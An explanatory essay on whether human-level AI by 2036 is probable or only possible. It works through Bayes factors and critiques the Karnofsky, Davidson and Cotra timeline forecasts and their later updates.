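# Is human-level AI within ten years probable, or only possible? What the evidence shows

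## What it takes to show that AGI is possible soon, and what it takes to show that it is probable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. This includes writing software, preparing a legal case and planning an experiment, but not plumbing or nursing, which also need a body. Building AGI has been a central aim of AI research since the field began at Dartmouth in 1956. Forecasters call an estimate of when AGI will be built a "timeline", and a timeline is short if it puts AGI within about ten years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, describes a shift in timelines over five years from mid-century dates toward the 2030s. It also reports that some heads of leading AI companies expect AGI within one to four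 years.

The end of 2036, ten years away, is a convenient date for comparing such forecasts, partly because two earlier ones ended then. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. He meant AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Five years later, his colleague Tom Davidson chose 2036 for his own forecast so that readers could compare the two results. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* put the chance of AGI by then at 8%, based only on how long and how hard people had tried to build it.

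The sentence "AGI could come within ten years" can make three different claims. The weakest is that AGI is possible in principle. A stronger claim is that the chance of AGI by 2036 is too large to ignore, which in practice means a minimum somewhere between 1% and 10%. The strongest is that AGI will more likely than not arrive by then, a chance above 50%. One can consistently accept the second claim and reject the third. In 2021, Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060, 24 years later, and about two-thirds by 2100.

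### What the forecaster is waiting for

Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI and closely related concepts. For the next ten years, the differences that matter most are between AI that automates AI research, AI that does all cognitive work, and AI that transforms the economy.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses a series of increasingly demanding milestones that starts with AI research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) puts the Automated Coder first, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. Next is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Then comes Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November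 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. On the same evidence, they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, roughly a coin toss.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a different bar for cognitive work. It reports a large panel's forecasts of when most panelists would agree that a certain kind of AI system existed. The system had to be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, supposing it happens, a median year of 2050. Because the 2050 date assumes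 that the system arrives, these figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and the same arithmetic gives about 20% by 2039.

Differences in definition probably explain little of the gap between 2050 and the late 2020s. Beating top experts is, if anything, harder than beating the 90th percentile. The panel's conditions on price, availability and general agreement could add some years, but hardly two decades. The rest of the gap comes from real disagreement, or from evidence that appeared after the panel answered in April and May. Sarma and colleagues also conclude that definitions account for some of the dispute over timelines, and that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

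The wording of a survey question can change the forecast dates even when the underlying question is nearly the same. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the second milestone also requires economic deployment, but AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* treats both as questions about what becomes feasible. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, most of the 69-year gap looks like an effect of wording. Instead of a single median year, AI Impacts recommends quoting two points of the combined forecast, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, which at least show how wide the spread is.

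Economic transformation is a different target from AI capability because it also depends on what people do with AI. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products and workflows, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. They cite electrification as a caution, since productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged the first adoption of electric power by two to four decades. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so AI may not have the same lag. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

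AGI might never have a transformative effect. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes seriously the possibility that it proves a "normal technology", as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued of AI, with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, but also allows that it could radically change the economy, science and politics. Specialists have also disagreed about whether automating AI research would transform the economy or have much milder effects. Because of this disagreement, METR (2025), an organization that measures AI capabilities, surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of prediction).

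Transformative AI could also come before AGI. Karnofsky designed the term to be more inclusive than AGI, so it covers a system that greatly speeds up science but lacks many human abilities. His more detailed definition also includes AI that could do the work of most of the world's full-time jobs at about the cost of employing people, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A date for "transformative AI" may therefore be when AI gains a capability or when it causes an upheaval, and readers need to check which.

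### What each claim needs

AGI is possible in principle if no barrier rules it out. The Dartmouth proposal conjectured that any feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to be made to simulate it. Few people in the present dispute reject this, but accepting it settles very little about when AGI might arrive. Davidson gave an initial weight of only 10% to AGI being impossible, yet estimated its probability at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Agreement among specialists that something is possible doesn't settle the timing either. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities. The interviewees agreed that AI could come to improve itself recursively but disagreed about when, and the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth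 than the people at the frontier companies.

Showing that the chance of AGI soon is too large to ignore takes more than showing that it is possible. It requires a route to AGI that could succeed in the time available, with no step so doubtful that it makes the overall chance negligible. It also requires a positive reason for the probability assigned. Karnofsky warned that being unable to prove a probability very low does not make it reasonably high. His test was whether an investigation could have lowered the estimate but did not. If the estimate would have stayed at 10% whatever a search for obstacles found, it was not based on that search.

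AGI by 2036 is probable only if it is more likely to arrive by then than not. Describing one route to it, however well, cannot show this, because there are many ways it could fail to arrive in time. Technical problems could stall progress, money or chips could run short, governments could intervene, or the public could turn against the technology. Progress could also continue but take until 2041. Even if each of these outcomes is unlikely, their combined probability could exceed 50%.

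If a scenario has five steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has only a 33% chance, even though every step is probable. But this calculation can understate the chance of reaching AGI, because there may be other routes. If a second, independent route also had a 33% chance, the chance that at least one works would be 55%. Real routes to AGI tend to share chips, investors and methods, so they will often fail together, and a second route adds less than this.

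*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known detailed scenario, describes superhuman AI arriving in 2027 and presents this as one of many possible futures. Kokotajlo and colleagues later clarified that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster might give 15% to 2027, less to every other year, and still put most of the probability after 2030. The scenario's detail helps a reader see how AGI might arrive and which steps in the story might fail, but it doesn't show how much probability lies outside the story.

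A forecast that assumes a condition can differ from the overall probability. Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown when they called SAR likely in 2027. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a milestone has a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is one in three. The overall chance is then about 47%, so the milestone is probable if nobody slows down but slightly improbable overall, even though the assumptions about the technology are the same.

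### How much evidence it takes

Probability theory gives a way to say how far a piece of evidence should move someone. One begins with a prior, the probability assigned before looking at the evidence, and writes it as odds: the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Bayes' rule then reads

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

The Bayes factor is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Even impressive evidence doesn't change the probability of the claim if the evidence is equally likely either way, because its Bayes factor is then 1.

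Davidson's 8% is a reasonable starting point, since he meant it as a prior for others to update. Six of the sixteen years it covered have since passed without AGI, which by itself would lower it a little. In odds, 8% is 0.08 divided by 0.92, or about 0.087. A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, so evidence must multiply the starting odds by about 11.5 to reach it. Reaching 90%, which corresponds to odds of 9, takes a factor of about 104. These factors depend heavily on the starting probability, and Davidson found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

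| Prior for AGI by 2036 | Bayes factor needed for 50% | Bayes factor needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 891 |
| 8% | 11.5 | 104 |
| 18% | 4.6 | 41 |

Getting from 8% to 10%, by contrast, takes evidence that multiplies the odds by less than 1.3. Karnofsky used the 8% to argue that forecasts like his own, at a little over 10%, did not face an enormous burden of proof, and he was right for a claim of that size. Getting from 8% to "more likely than not" takes a factor about nine times as large.

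A factor of 11.5 is large for one observation. Suppose some striking new AI result was certain to appear by now if AGI is coming by 2036. For its factor to be 11.5, it must also have had less than a 9% chance of appearing if AGI is *not* coming by 2036. That second condition is hard to meet, because a world in which AGI arrives in 2045 would also have had fast progress and broken records in the 2020s. If a result had an 80% chance of appearing in the first case and a 40% chance in the second, its factor is 2, which raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 15%.

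Several pieces of evidence can make AGI by 2036 probable even if no single piece can, because each independent piece multiplies the odds. Two independent findings with a factor of 4 each multiply the odds by 16, which raises a probability of 8% to about 58%. If the second finding only repeats the first, its factor is 1, and the probability rises to only about 26%. Usually the findings partly overlap. If the second has a factor of 2 given the first, the probability is about 41%. Whether AGI by 2036 comes out as probable can therefore depend on how independent the findings are. Contrary evidence is counted in the same way, with factors below 1.

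Sarma and colleagues treat the move toward earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models as a stronger signal because they consider the methods independent. But they also note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors and so weakens the case for independence. The methods also overlap in practice, because survey respondents read the models and people who bet on prediction markets read both.

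The forecasts of November 2026 show how the same evidence can be counted more than once. Lifland and colleagues named one METR report, on how fast research was moving at the AI company Anthropic, as the biggest single source of their change of mind. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, described many other people revising their timelines in response to that report. Counting each of those revisions as further evidence, on top of the report itself, counts much of the same evidence several times. Mowshowitz also complained that people should have asked what they expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to say. This is a point about Bayes factors, though he did not put it that way. Those who already believed the company's own account of its pace had less to learn from a report that confirmed it.

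### What the probability is for

How high the probability of AGI needs to be depends on the decision it informs. Suppose preparation costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50 if AGI arrives by 2036. Preparation is well worth the money at a 10% chance, when it prevents an average loss of 5, but not at 1%, when it prevents an average loss of 0.5. For a decision like that, arguing over whether the chance is 30% or 60% is mostly wasted effort. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with a crisis over Taiwan, for which defense planners prepare without first agreeing that it is likely. They also acknowledge that, taken to extremes, such reasoning can justify nearly any precaution, and that the costs of premature regulation are easy to overlook because they are spread across many people and nobody can count the inventions that never happened. A 10% chance therefore justifies preparation only if the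 cost is low enough.

A plan that works only if AGI comes by a given date can require evidence that AGI is probable by then, not just possible. If a government cancels a twenty-year training program because it expects machines to do the work, and would lose as much by being wrong as it would gain by being right, the probability that machines will be able to do the work in time must be above 50% to justify the decision. If it would lose three times as much, the probability must be above 75%. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish investments that are useful on any timeline, such as the expertise to evaluate AI systems, from strategies that make sense only on some timelines.

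Mowshowitz applied this to the earliest dates now being forecast. He put the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that others had begun to treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline when it was only a possibility. He argued that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it assumes 2027 and has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

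## The 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance by 2036

Karnofsky made his estimate to help decide how to spend money. In 2016 he headed Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that was about to make the risks of advanced AI one of its main priorities. He wrote that without the estimate, AI would probably still have been a priority, but a lower one. For this purpose, he only had to show that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was high enough to plan for, even if transformative AI wasn't likely by then.

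He was fairly but not highly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would support his estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He also wrote that he had seen no data or arguments that would justify confidence about the timing, and that trying to estimate it might be futile.

These claims are about how robust a probability is, or how little it would change with further investigation. The chance that a well-tested coin lands heads is a robust 50%. In a tennis match between two players you know nothing about, you would also give each a 50% chance of winning, but checking their rankings could change one player's chance to 90%. Karnofsky's estimate was more like the one for the tennis match, except that he thought further research was unlikely to bring it below 10%.

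A consistent forecaster's probability equals the average of the estimates that further investigation might produce, weighted by how likely each one is. If Karnofsky was 80% sure that a full investigation would give at least 10%, his own probability had to be at least 8%. It could have been far higher, because his claim would be correct whether the investigation gave 12% or 70%.

### How Karnofsky reached 10%

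He started with surveys and trends, and gave them little weight. In the survey he thought most useful, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2014, AI researchers estimated when there would be a 10% chance of AI that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, so at face value the survey supported his figure. But he thought the respondents had mostly answered off the cuff. Their dates could be too early because they were enthusiastic about AI, or too late if they projected past progress forward without allowing for the new money and people entering the field. The most relevant trend was in computing power. Affordable computers had perhaps already matched the brain's processing power, or had a reasonable chance of doing so within 20 years, but this was weak evidence of what anyone could get them to do.

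Karnofsky relied much more on long conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all early-career AI researchers and friends of his. A central question was whether different kinds of thinking need different algorithms. Reading the scientific literature, choosing a good question and designing an experiment might each need its own algorithm, and automating science would then take a great many separate discoveries. Or the brain might reuse a few algorithms, in which case a few general methods could be enough. Karnofsky thought what people knew about AI and the brain in 2016 fitted either view.

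Recent progress had given the second view some support. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, had cut the best error rate in a well-known image-recognition contest from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015. A trained human's error rate was 5.1%. Similar methods had improved speech recognition and produced programs that beat one of the world's best Go players and learned dozens of Atari games without being tuned for each. Karnofsky concluded that deep learning plus perhaps one to three more breakthroughs of the same importance might be enough for transformative AI. He called this a real possibility but not a likely one.

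The advisers then worked with three other researchers on a list of "core open problems", kinds of human reasoning that nobody had reproduced in a machine. The list didn't look especially long, some of the problems might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, which had several steps he could name that would involve slow experiments and regulators. He gave cultured meat no more than a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years. The combined judgment of the people who drew up the AI list pointed to at least a 10% chance of transformative AI.

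He also considered the field's past forecasts. Researchers had been too optimistic in the early decades, and he thought he might well have believed them, but their forecasts since the 1970s had been fairly cautious. So he discounted researchers' enthusiasm somewhat but did not dismiss it.

### Why the argument supports a minimum

Almost all of this evidence bears on whether 10% was too high. Karnofsky listed findings that would have lowered his estimate, including a longer and more varied list of problems, more pessimistic advisers, and computers still decades short of the brain's processing power, but he found none of them. He didn't say what would have raised his estimate above 50%, and a search for obstacles isn't a good way to show that the probability is that high. People can list only the problems they have thought of, and he accepted that there could be many others. A short list in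 2016 is about what we'd expect if transformative AI arrives in 2034, but the same list wouldn't be very surprising if transformative AI arrives in 2060.

Suppose, for illustration, that breakthroughs as important as deep learning come at random, about once a decade, and that there is an even chance that a few of them would be enough for human-level AI.

| Breakthroughs needed | Chance they come within 20 years | After halving for the doubt that a few are enough |
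|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 43% |
| 2 | 59% | 30% |
| 3 | 32% | 16% |

Every figure in the last column is above 10%. None is above 50%, even though the figures don't allow for the time it takes to turn an idea into a working system. To call transformative AI probable by 2036, Karnofsky would have needed good reason to think both that a few general methods are enough and that they would come quickly, and he didn't claim either.

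Outsiders also couldn't check the most important evidence. The list of problems was unpublished, the advisers were not a representative sample, and the conversations were undocumented. Karnofsky acknowledged this and said he didn't expect the post to convince many readers. He had discussed his conclusions with a significant number of other researchers, in confidence and often briefly, and few of them seemed to find his view clearly unreasonable. That is somewhat reassuring about the 10% figure, but it doesn't show that those researchers shared his view.

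One of his worries was that unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from data that nobody has labeled, might prove very hard and slow the whole field. Instead it became the basis of modern language models, which learn mostly by predicting ordinary text. This outcome favors the estimate. It is also evidence, unavailable in 2016, that a few general methods can achieve a lot.

### A starting point from effort alone

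Davidson wanted a starting point that depended less on people's intuitions about the technology. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and each year learned only how many people were working on AI, how much computation they used, and whether AGI existed yet.

Laplace's rule of succession is the classic tool for such a problem. If something has failed n times in n attempts, the rule puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(n + 2). If each year since 1956 counts as one attempt, AI researchers had failed 64 times by the end of 2020. The rule then gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in 2021 and a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is too high because ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast.

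Davidson's solution was to let the forecaster choose p, the chance of success on the first trial. After n failed trials, the chance on the next one is

1 / (1/p + n).

With p = 1/2, this is Laplace's rule again. A smaller p means more doubt at the start and less change in the estimate after each failure. Ten failures reduce a chance of 1/2 to 1/12, but a chance of 1/50 only to 1/60.

Davidson's preferred value, with years as trials, was 1/300. After 64 failures, the chance for 2021 is 1/(300 + 64) = 1/364, or about 0.27%. If 2021 passes without AGI, the chance for 2022 is 1/365, and so on down to 1/379 for 2036. The chance that all sixteen years pass without AGI is

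363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 95.8%,

since everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

The value of 1/300 came from comparisons with other projects. Davidson listed 11 major achievements of science and engineering, which had taken a median of 75 years. Allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, he thought a serious field might have about a 25% chance of reaching a central goal within a century, which corresponds to 1/300. A comparison with famous mathematical conjectures gave about 1/170, though he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He considered these comparisons fairly weak and thought a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

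Counting years treats 1960, when hardly anyone worked on AI, the same as 2020. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in all the research effort ever spent on AI. He set the chance per trial so that the answer would stay the same for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research. AI research had been growing at about 11% a year, so each of its years contained about 2.5 times as many trials. In effect, the 64 past years become about 159 and the next 16 become about 40. By the same formula, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%. The result only doubles because faster growth adds past failures as well as future trials.

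Davidson also counted increases in the computation used to train the largest AI system. To convert between research and computation, he used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition result 44-fold in seven years, a period in which total research effort roughly doubled. He therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. With p still at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 7% if the most expensive training run by then cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. Comparisons with the computation done by brains and by evolution raised his central estimate to 15%.

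| What counts as a trial | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more total research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Weighted combination | 1% | 8% | 18% |

For the combined central estimate, Davidson initially gave each of the three kinds of trial a weight of 30% and put the other 10% on AGI being impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions that had assigned the highest probability to AGI before 2020.

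The 8% central estimate for 2036 is now out of date. Davidson calculated that it would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025, mainly because fewer years would remain. To reach 50%, other evidence has to multiply the odds by about 21 from 4.6%, compared with 11.5 from 8%.

### Karnofsky's "burden of proof"

Many people first react to forecasts of transformative AI by thinking they are too wild to believe without overwhelming evidence. In 2021, Karnofsky looked for what could justify this reaction, and suggested that it usually reflects a simple way of viewing the claim that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, when a founder says her startup will be the next Google, people think of the huge number of startups that didn't become Google. This simple view sets a prior, which the founder needs enough evidence to overcome.

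Karnofsky then looked for a view of this kind that would count heavily against transformative AI. Davidson's figures and the history of hype did not, but an argument from the number of centuries counted more. Karnofsky gave a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history, and only one century can be. Even after allowing for how unusual the present is, he got a prior of about 1 in 1,000, about 100 times lower than the chance he was defending.

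The most important argument about 2036 concerns economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and transformative AI would suddenly break that pattern. Karnofsky wrote that this made him especially skeptical of forecasts for 2036 and earlier. His main reply was that growth has sped up over human history, and that projecting this forward gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. This supports his case for transformative AI this century, but that whole range is after 2036.

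So the essay is a good answer to someone who gives transformative AI by 2036 a one-in-a-thousand chance because the idea sounds absurd, but it adds little to the case for a high probability. Karnofsky said that no field of experts studied the question, so his claims neither contradicted an expert consensus nor had the support of one.

### Objections to the starting point

Davidson's result depends heavily on p. With years as trials, a p of 1/50 gives 12% by 2036, 1/1,000 gives 1.5% and 1/3,000 gives 0.5%. The starting date matters much less. Even if the effort to build AGI began in 5000 BC, the 4.2% falls only to about 3%, after allowing for how slowly technology changed in ancient times. Decades of failure alone therefore can't justify an estimate well below 1%. Someone who holds that estimate must have other evidence, or think that AGI looked from the start like a project of many centuries.

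The formula also limits how high the estimate can go. If each year counts as one trial, there have been 64 failures, and no value of p gives more than a 20% chance by 2036. With p at 1/300, the chance reaches 50% only after another 363 years. Counting research or computation instead of years and starting the count later raises the result, but the highest figure in Davidson's summary is 28%. This limit comes from the method rather than from evidence about AI. A forecaster who looks only at effort and failure will almost never find success probable within a period much shorter than the effort so far. If AGI by 2036 is probable, the reason has to come from what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, which Davidson deliberately left out.

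Some readers thought Davidson had been too harsh on Laplace's rule. In the comments on Open Philanthropy's summary of the report, one reader calculated that the rule gives about 10% by 2036 even if AGI is ruled out until 2028, and that counting in days instead of years makes little difference. Davidson replied that the unit stops mattering only after so many failures that the rule would already have made AGI almost certain. The same reader suspected that a low p might count the failures twice, since AGI seems "highly ambitious" partly because people have failed to build it. Davidson thought AGI would have seemed ambitious in 1956 anyway, but admitted that knowing about the failures could have influenced his choice of p and made his range too conservative.

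A more basic complaint is that nobody builds AGI by repeating the same attempt. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the approach as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, attempts that each succeed or fail, with the same chance of success every time. One commenter on it objected that there is no clear "first trial", that assigning one a probability makes no sense, and that the result is useless.

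Davidson agreed that the picture is unrealistic and tested how much this matters. He modeled AGI as requiring several separate achievements and kept the chance of success in the first hundred years the same. With two achievements instead of one, the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4%, because needing more than one makes early success less likely and shifts more of the probability to later decades.

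That result holds only if the forecaster doesn't know how many of the achievements are still missing. Suppose three are missing, people have tried for each since 1956, and Laplace's rule gives each a separate 20% chance by 2036. The chance of getting all three by then is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But this calculation treats the achievements as completely independent. It would treat the last three problems out of 1,000 as no easier even if researchers had easily solved the other 997. Whether the remaining problems are independent is close to the question that Karnofsky discussed with his advisers in 2016. If one general method can solve many of them, it makes sense to treat AGI as something like a single event, but if each needs its own method, even 8% could be far too high.

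### What the forecasters have said since

In his replies to commenters, Davidson put the central estimate at about 4% if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2028.

Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, and discusses his job there in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Amodei, one of his three advisers in 2016, runs the company, which has predicted AGI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says it isn't clear how probable Anthropic thinks this is, although phrases like "we expect" suggest more than 50%. Redwood forecasts that the prediction will clearly have failed by mid-2027, but it expects AI by early 2027 to succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled research engineer a full day.

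Anthropic's prediction is far bolder than anything Karnofsky took from his advisers in 2016, and the company has a large commercial stake in fast progress. If the prediction fails, that will count against Anthropic's judgment of timing, but it will be little evidence against the 2016 estimate, which allowed until 2036. Even if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, the 10% could have been right, because an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times out of ten.

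## The 2020 forecast from computing power

Davidson counted increases in computation without estimating how much AGI would require. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), his colleague Ajeya Cotra had already tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model, and then the year when somebody could afford it.

She measured computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) to train. Nobody knew how much more a transformative model would take, so she looked for comparisons in biology, where general intelligence already exists, and called them anchors.

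### Six estimates of the requirement

Three of the six anchors start from the size of the brain. Cotra's central estimate was that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times that, to allow for designs less efficient than the brain's. A neural network of that size, built like those of 2020, would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The cost of training it is then

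training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per data point × number of data points.

The number of data points grows with the number of parameters. The seconds per data point depend on how long the model has to work before it gets useful feedback, which she called the effective horizon length. These are seconds of work at human speed, which a fast computer can get through sooner. A model that learns to predict the next word gets feedback about once a second, but one that learns to master new professions might need months of experience for each data point. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible. This was her biggest source of uncertainty, so she made three versions, with median horizons of 32 seconds, about 9 hours and about a year.

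The genome anchor also uses a brain-sized model and a horizon of years, but the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does in its first 32 years, which is 10²⁴ FLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds). Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because AI systems learn much less from each example than people do. For example, a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text.

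For the evolution anchor, she added up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. She took a tiny worm as the typical ancestor, with about 10²¹ alive at any time, each doing 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Anchor | Median FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
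| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | More | 10% |

The weights are judgments, and Cotra expected other people to choose different ones. She favored the medium horizon because she thought researchers would find ways around the longest tasks, such as splitting them into parts or giving feedback along the way. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because, if so little computation were enough, some rich company would probably have built transformative AI already. She therefore ruled out amounts below 10²³ FLOP, which the largest training run of 2019 had already used, and gave less weight to amounts between that and 10²⁷.

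### From a requirement to a date

The computation required for training falls as algorithms improve, and the amount companies can afford rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. For the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two years, up to a 1,000-fold reduction. She expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and that amount to double every two and a half years. She expected the largest training budget to be $1 billion in 2025 and to double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output.

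| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10³³ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10³² |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 2044 | $430 billion | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

The median requirement becomes affordable in about 2044. But each anchor has a wide range of possible requirements around its median, so Cotra repeated the calculation across those ranges and combined the results by weight. Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* summarizes the outcome as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Other summaries give slightly later medians of 2052 (Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*) and about 2055 (Karnofsky's *AI Timelines*). All of these support Karnofsky's estimate of more than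 10% by 2036, but none makes transformative AI probable by then.

In that 2022 update, Cotra raised her own estimate to 35% by 2036 and moved her median to about 2040, mainly because she now thought a less capable model would be enough. She had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can. She now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because the automated researchers could quickly develop the remaining abilities. Such a model might also need only short-horizon training, since code is plentiful and easy to test. She calculated that going from 15% to 35% takes a Bayes factor of about 3. Going from 35% to 50% would take a further factor of 1.9.

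### How the inputs turned out

The forecast of raw computation has held up well. With Cotra's 2020 figures for prices and budgets, the largest affordable training run in early 2026 would be about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's long-run trend implies that the largest runs are about 10²⁷ FLOP.

She expected algorithms to improve much more slowly than they did. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her assumptions, and those of a similar model that Davidson published in 2023, with Epoch AI's later data. Algorithms had been making training about 3 times as efficient each year, while the two forecasters had expected about 1.3 times. Effective compute, which is computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year rather than the expected 3.6-fold.

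Cotra said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was the same image-recognition result that Davidson used, in which the computation needed halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years, because nobody can directly optimize the training of a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. If efficiency triples each year, the halving time is under eight months. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image-recognition task was easy.

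The error changes the dates considerably. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year would reach the medium-horizon requirement in about 2041, and growing 10.7-fold a year would reach it in about 2032. On the faster trend, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's median in 2025. It would pass the short-horizon median in 2028, the genome median in 2031, the long-horizon median in 2035 and the evolution median in 2038. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, the result was AGI in 2030.

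That result matches what many forecasters now believe, but it doesn't independently confirm their view. Crox corrected the growth rates, which people can measure, but nobody can measure how much computing power human-level AI requires until someone has built it.

The faster trend also exceeds one of Cotra's limits. She let algorithms reduce the medium-horizon requirement by at most 1,000-fold by 2100, but at a threefold reduction each year they would reach that limit by late 2026. Meeting the requirement in 2032 takes a reduction of about 200,000-fold. Cotra may well have set the limit too low, but Epoch measured efficiency gains on tasks that models can already do, and those gains may not carry over in full to abilities that no model has.

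Some critics had seen that the forecast depended on a few uncertain inputs. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things and had based her estimate of how fast algorithms would improve on one paper about image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, wrote two years after her report that algorithms would probably improve faster than she expected. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain inputs instead of ranges. Astral Codex Ten agrees that ranges might have exposed the problem, since the original model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median in typical forecasts today.

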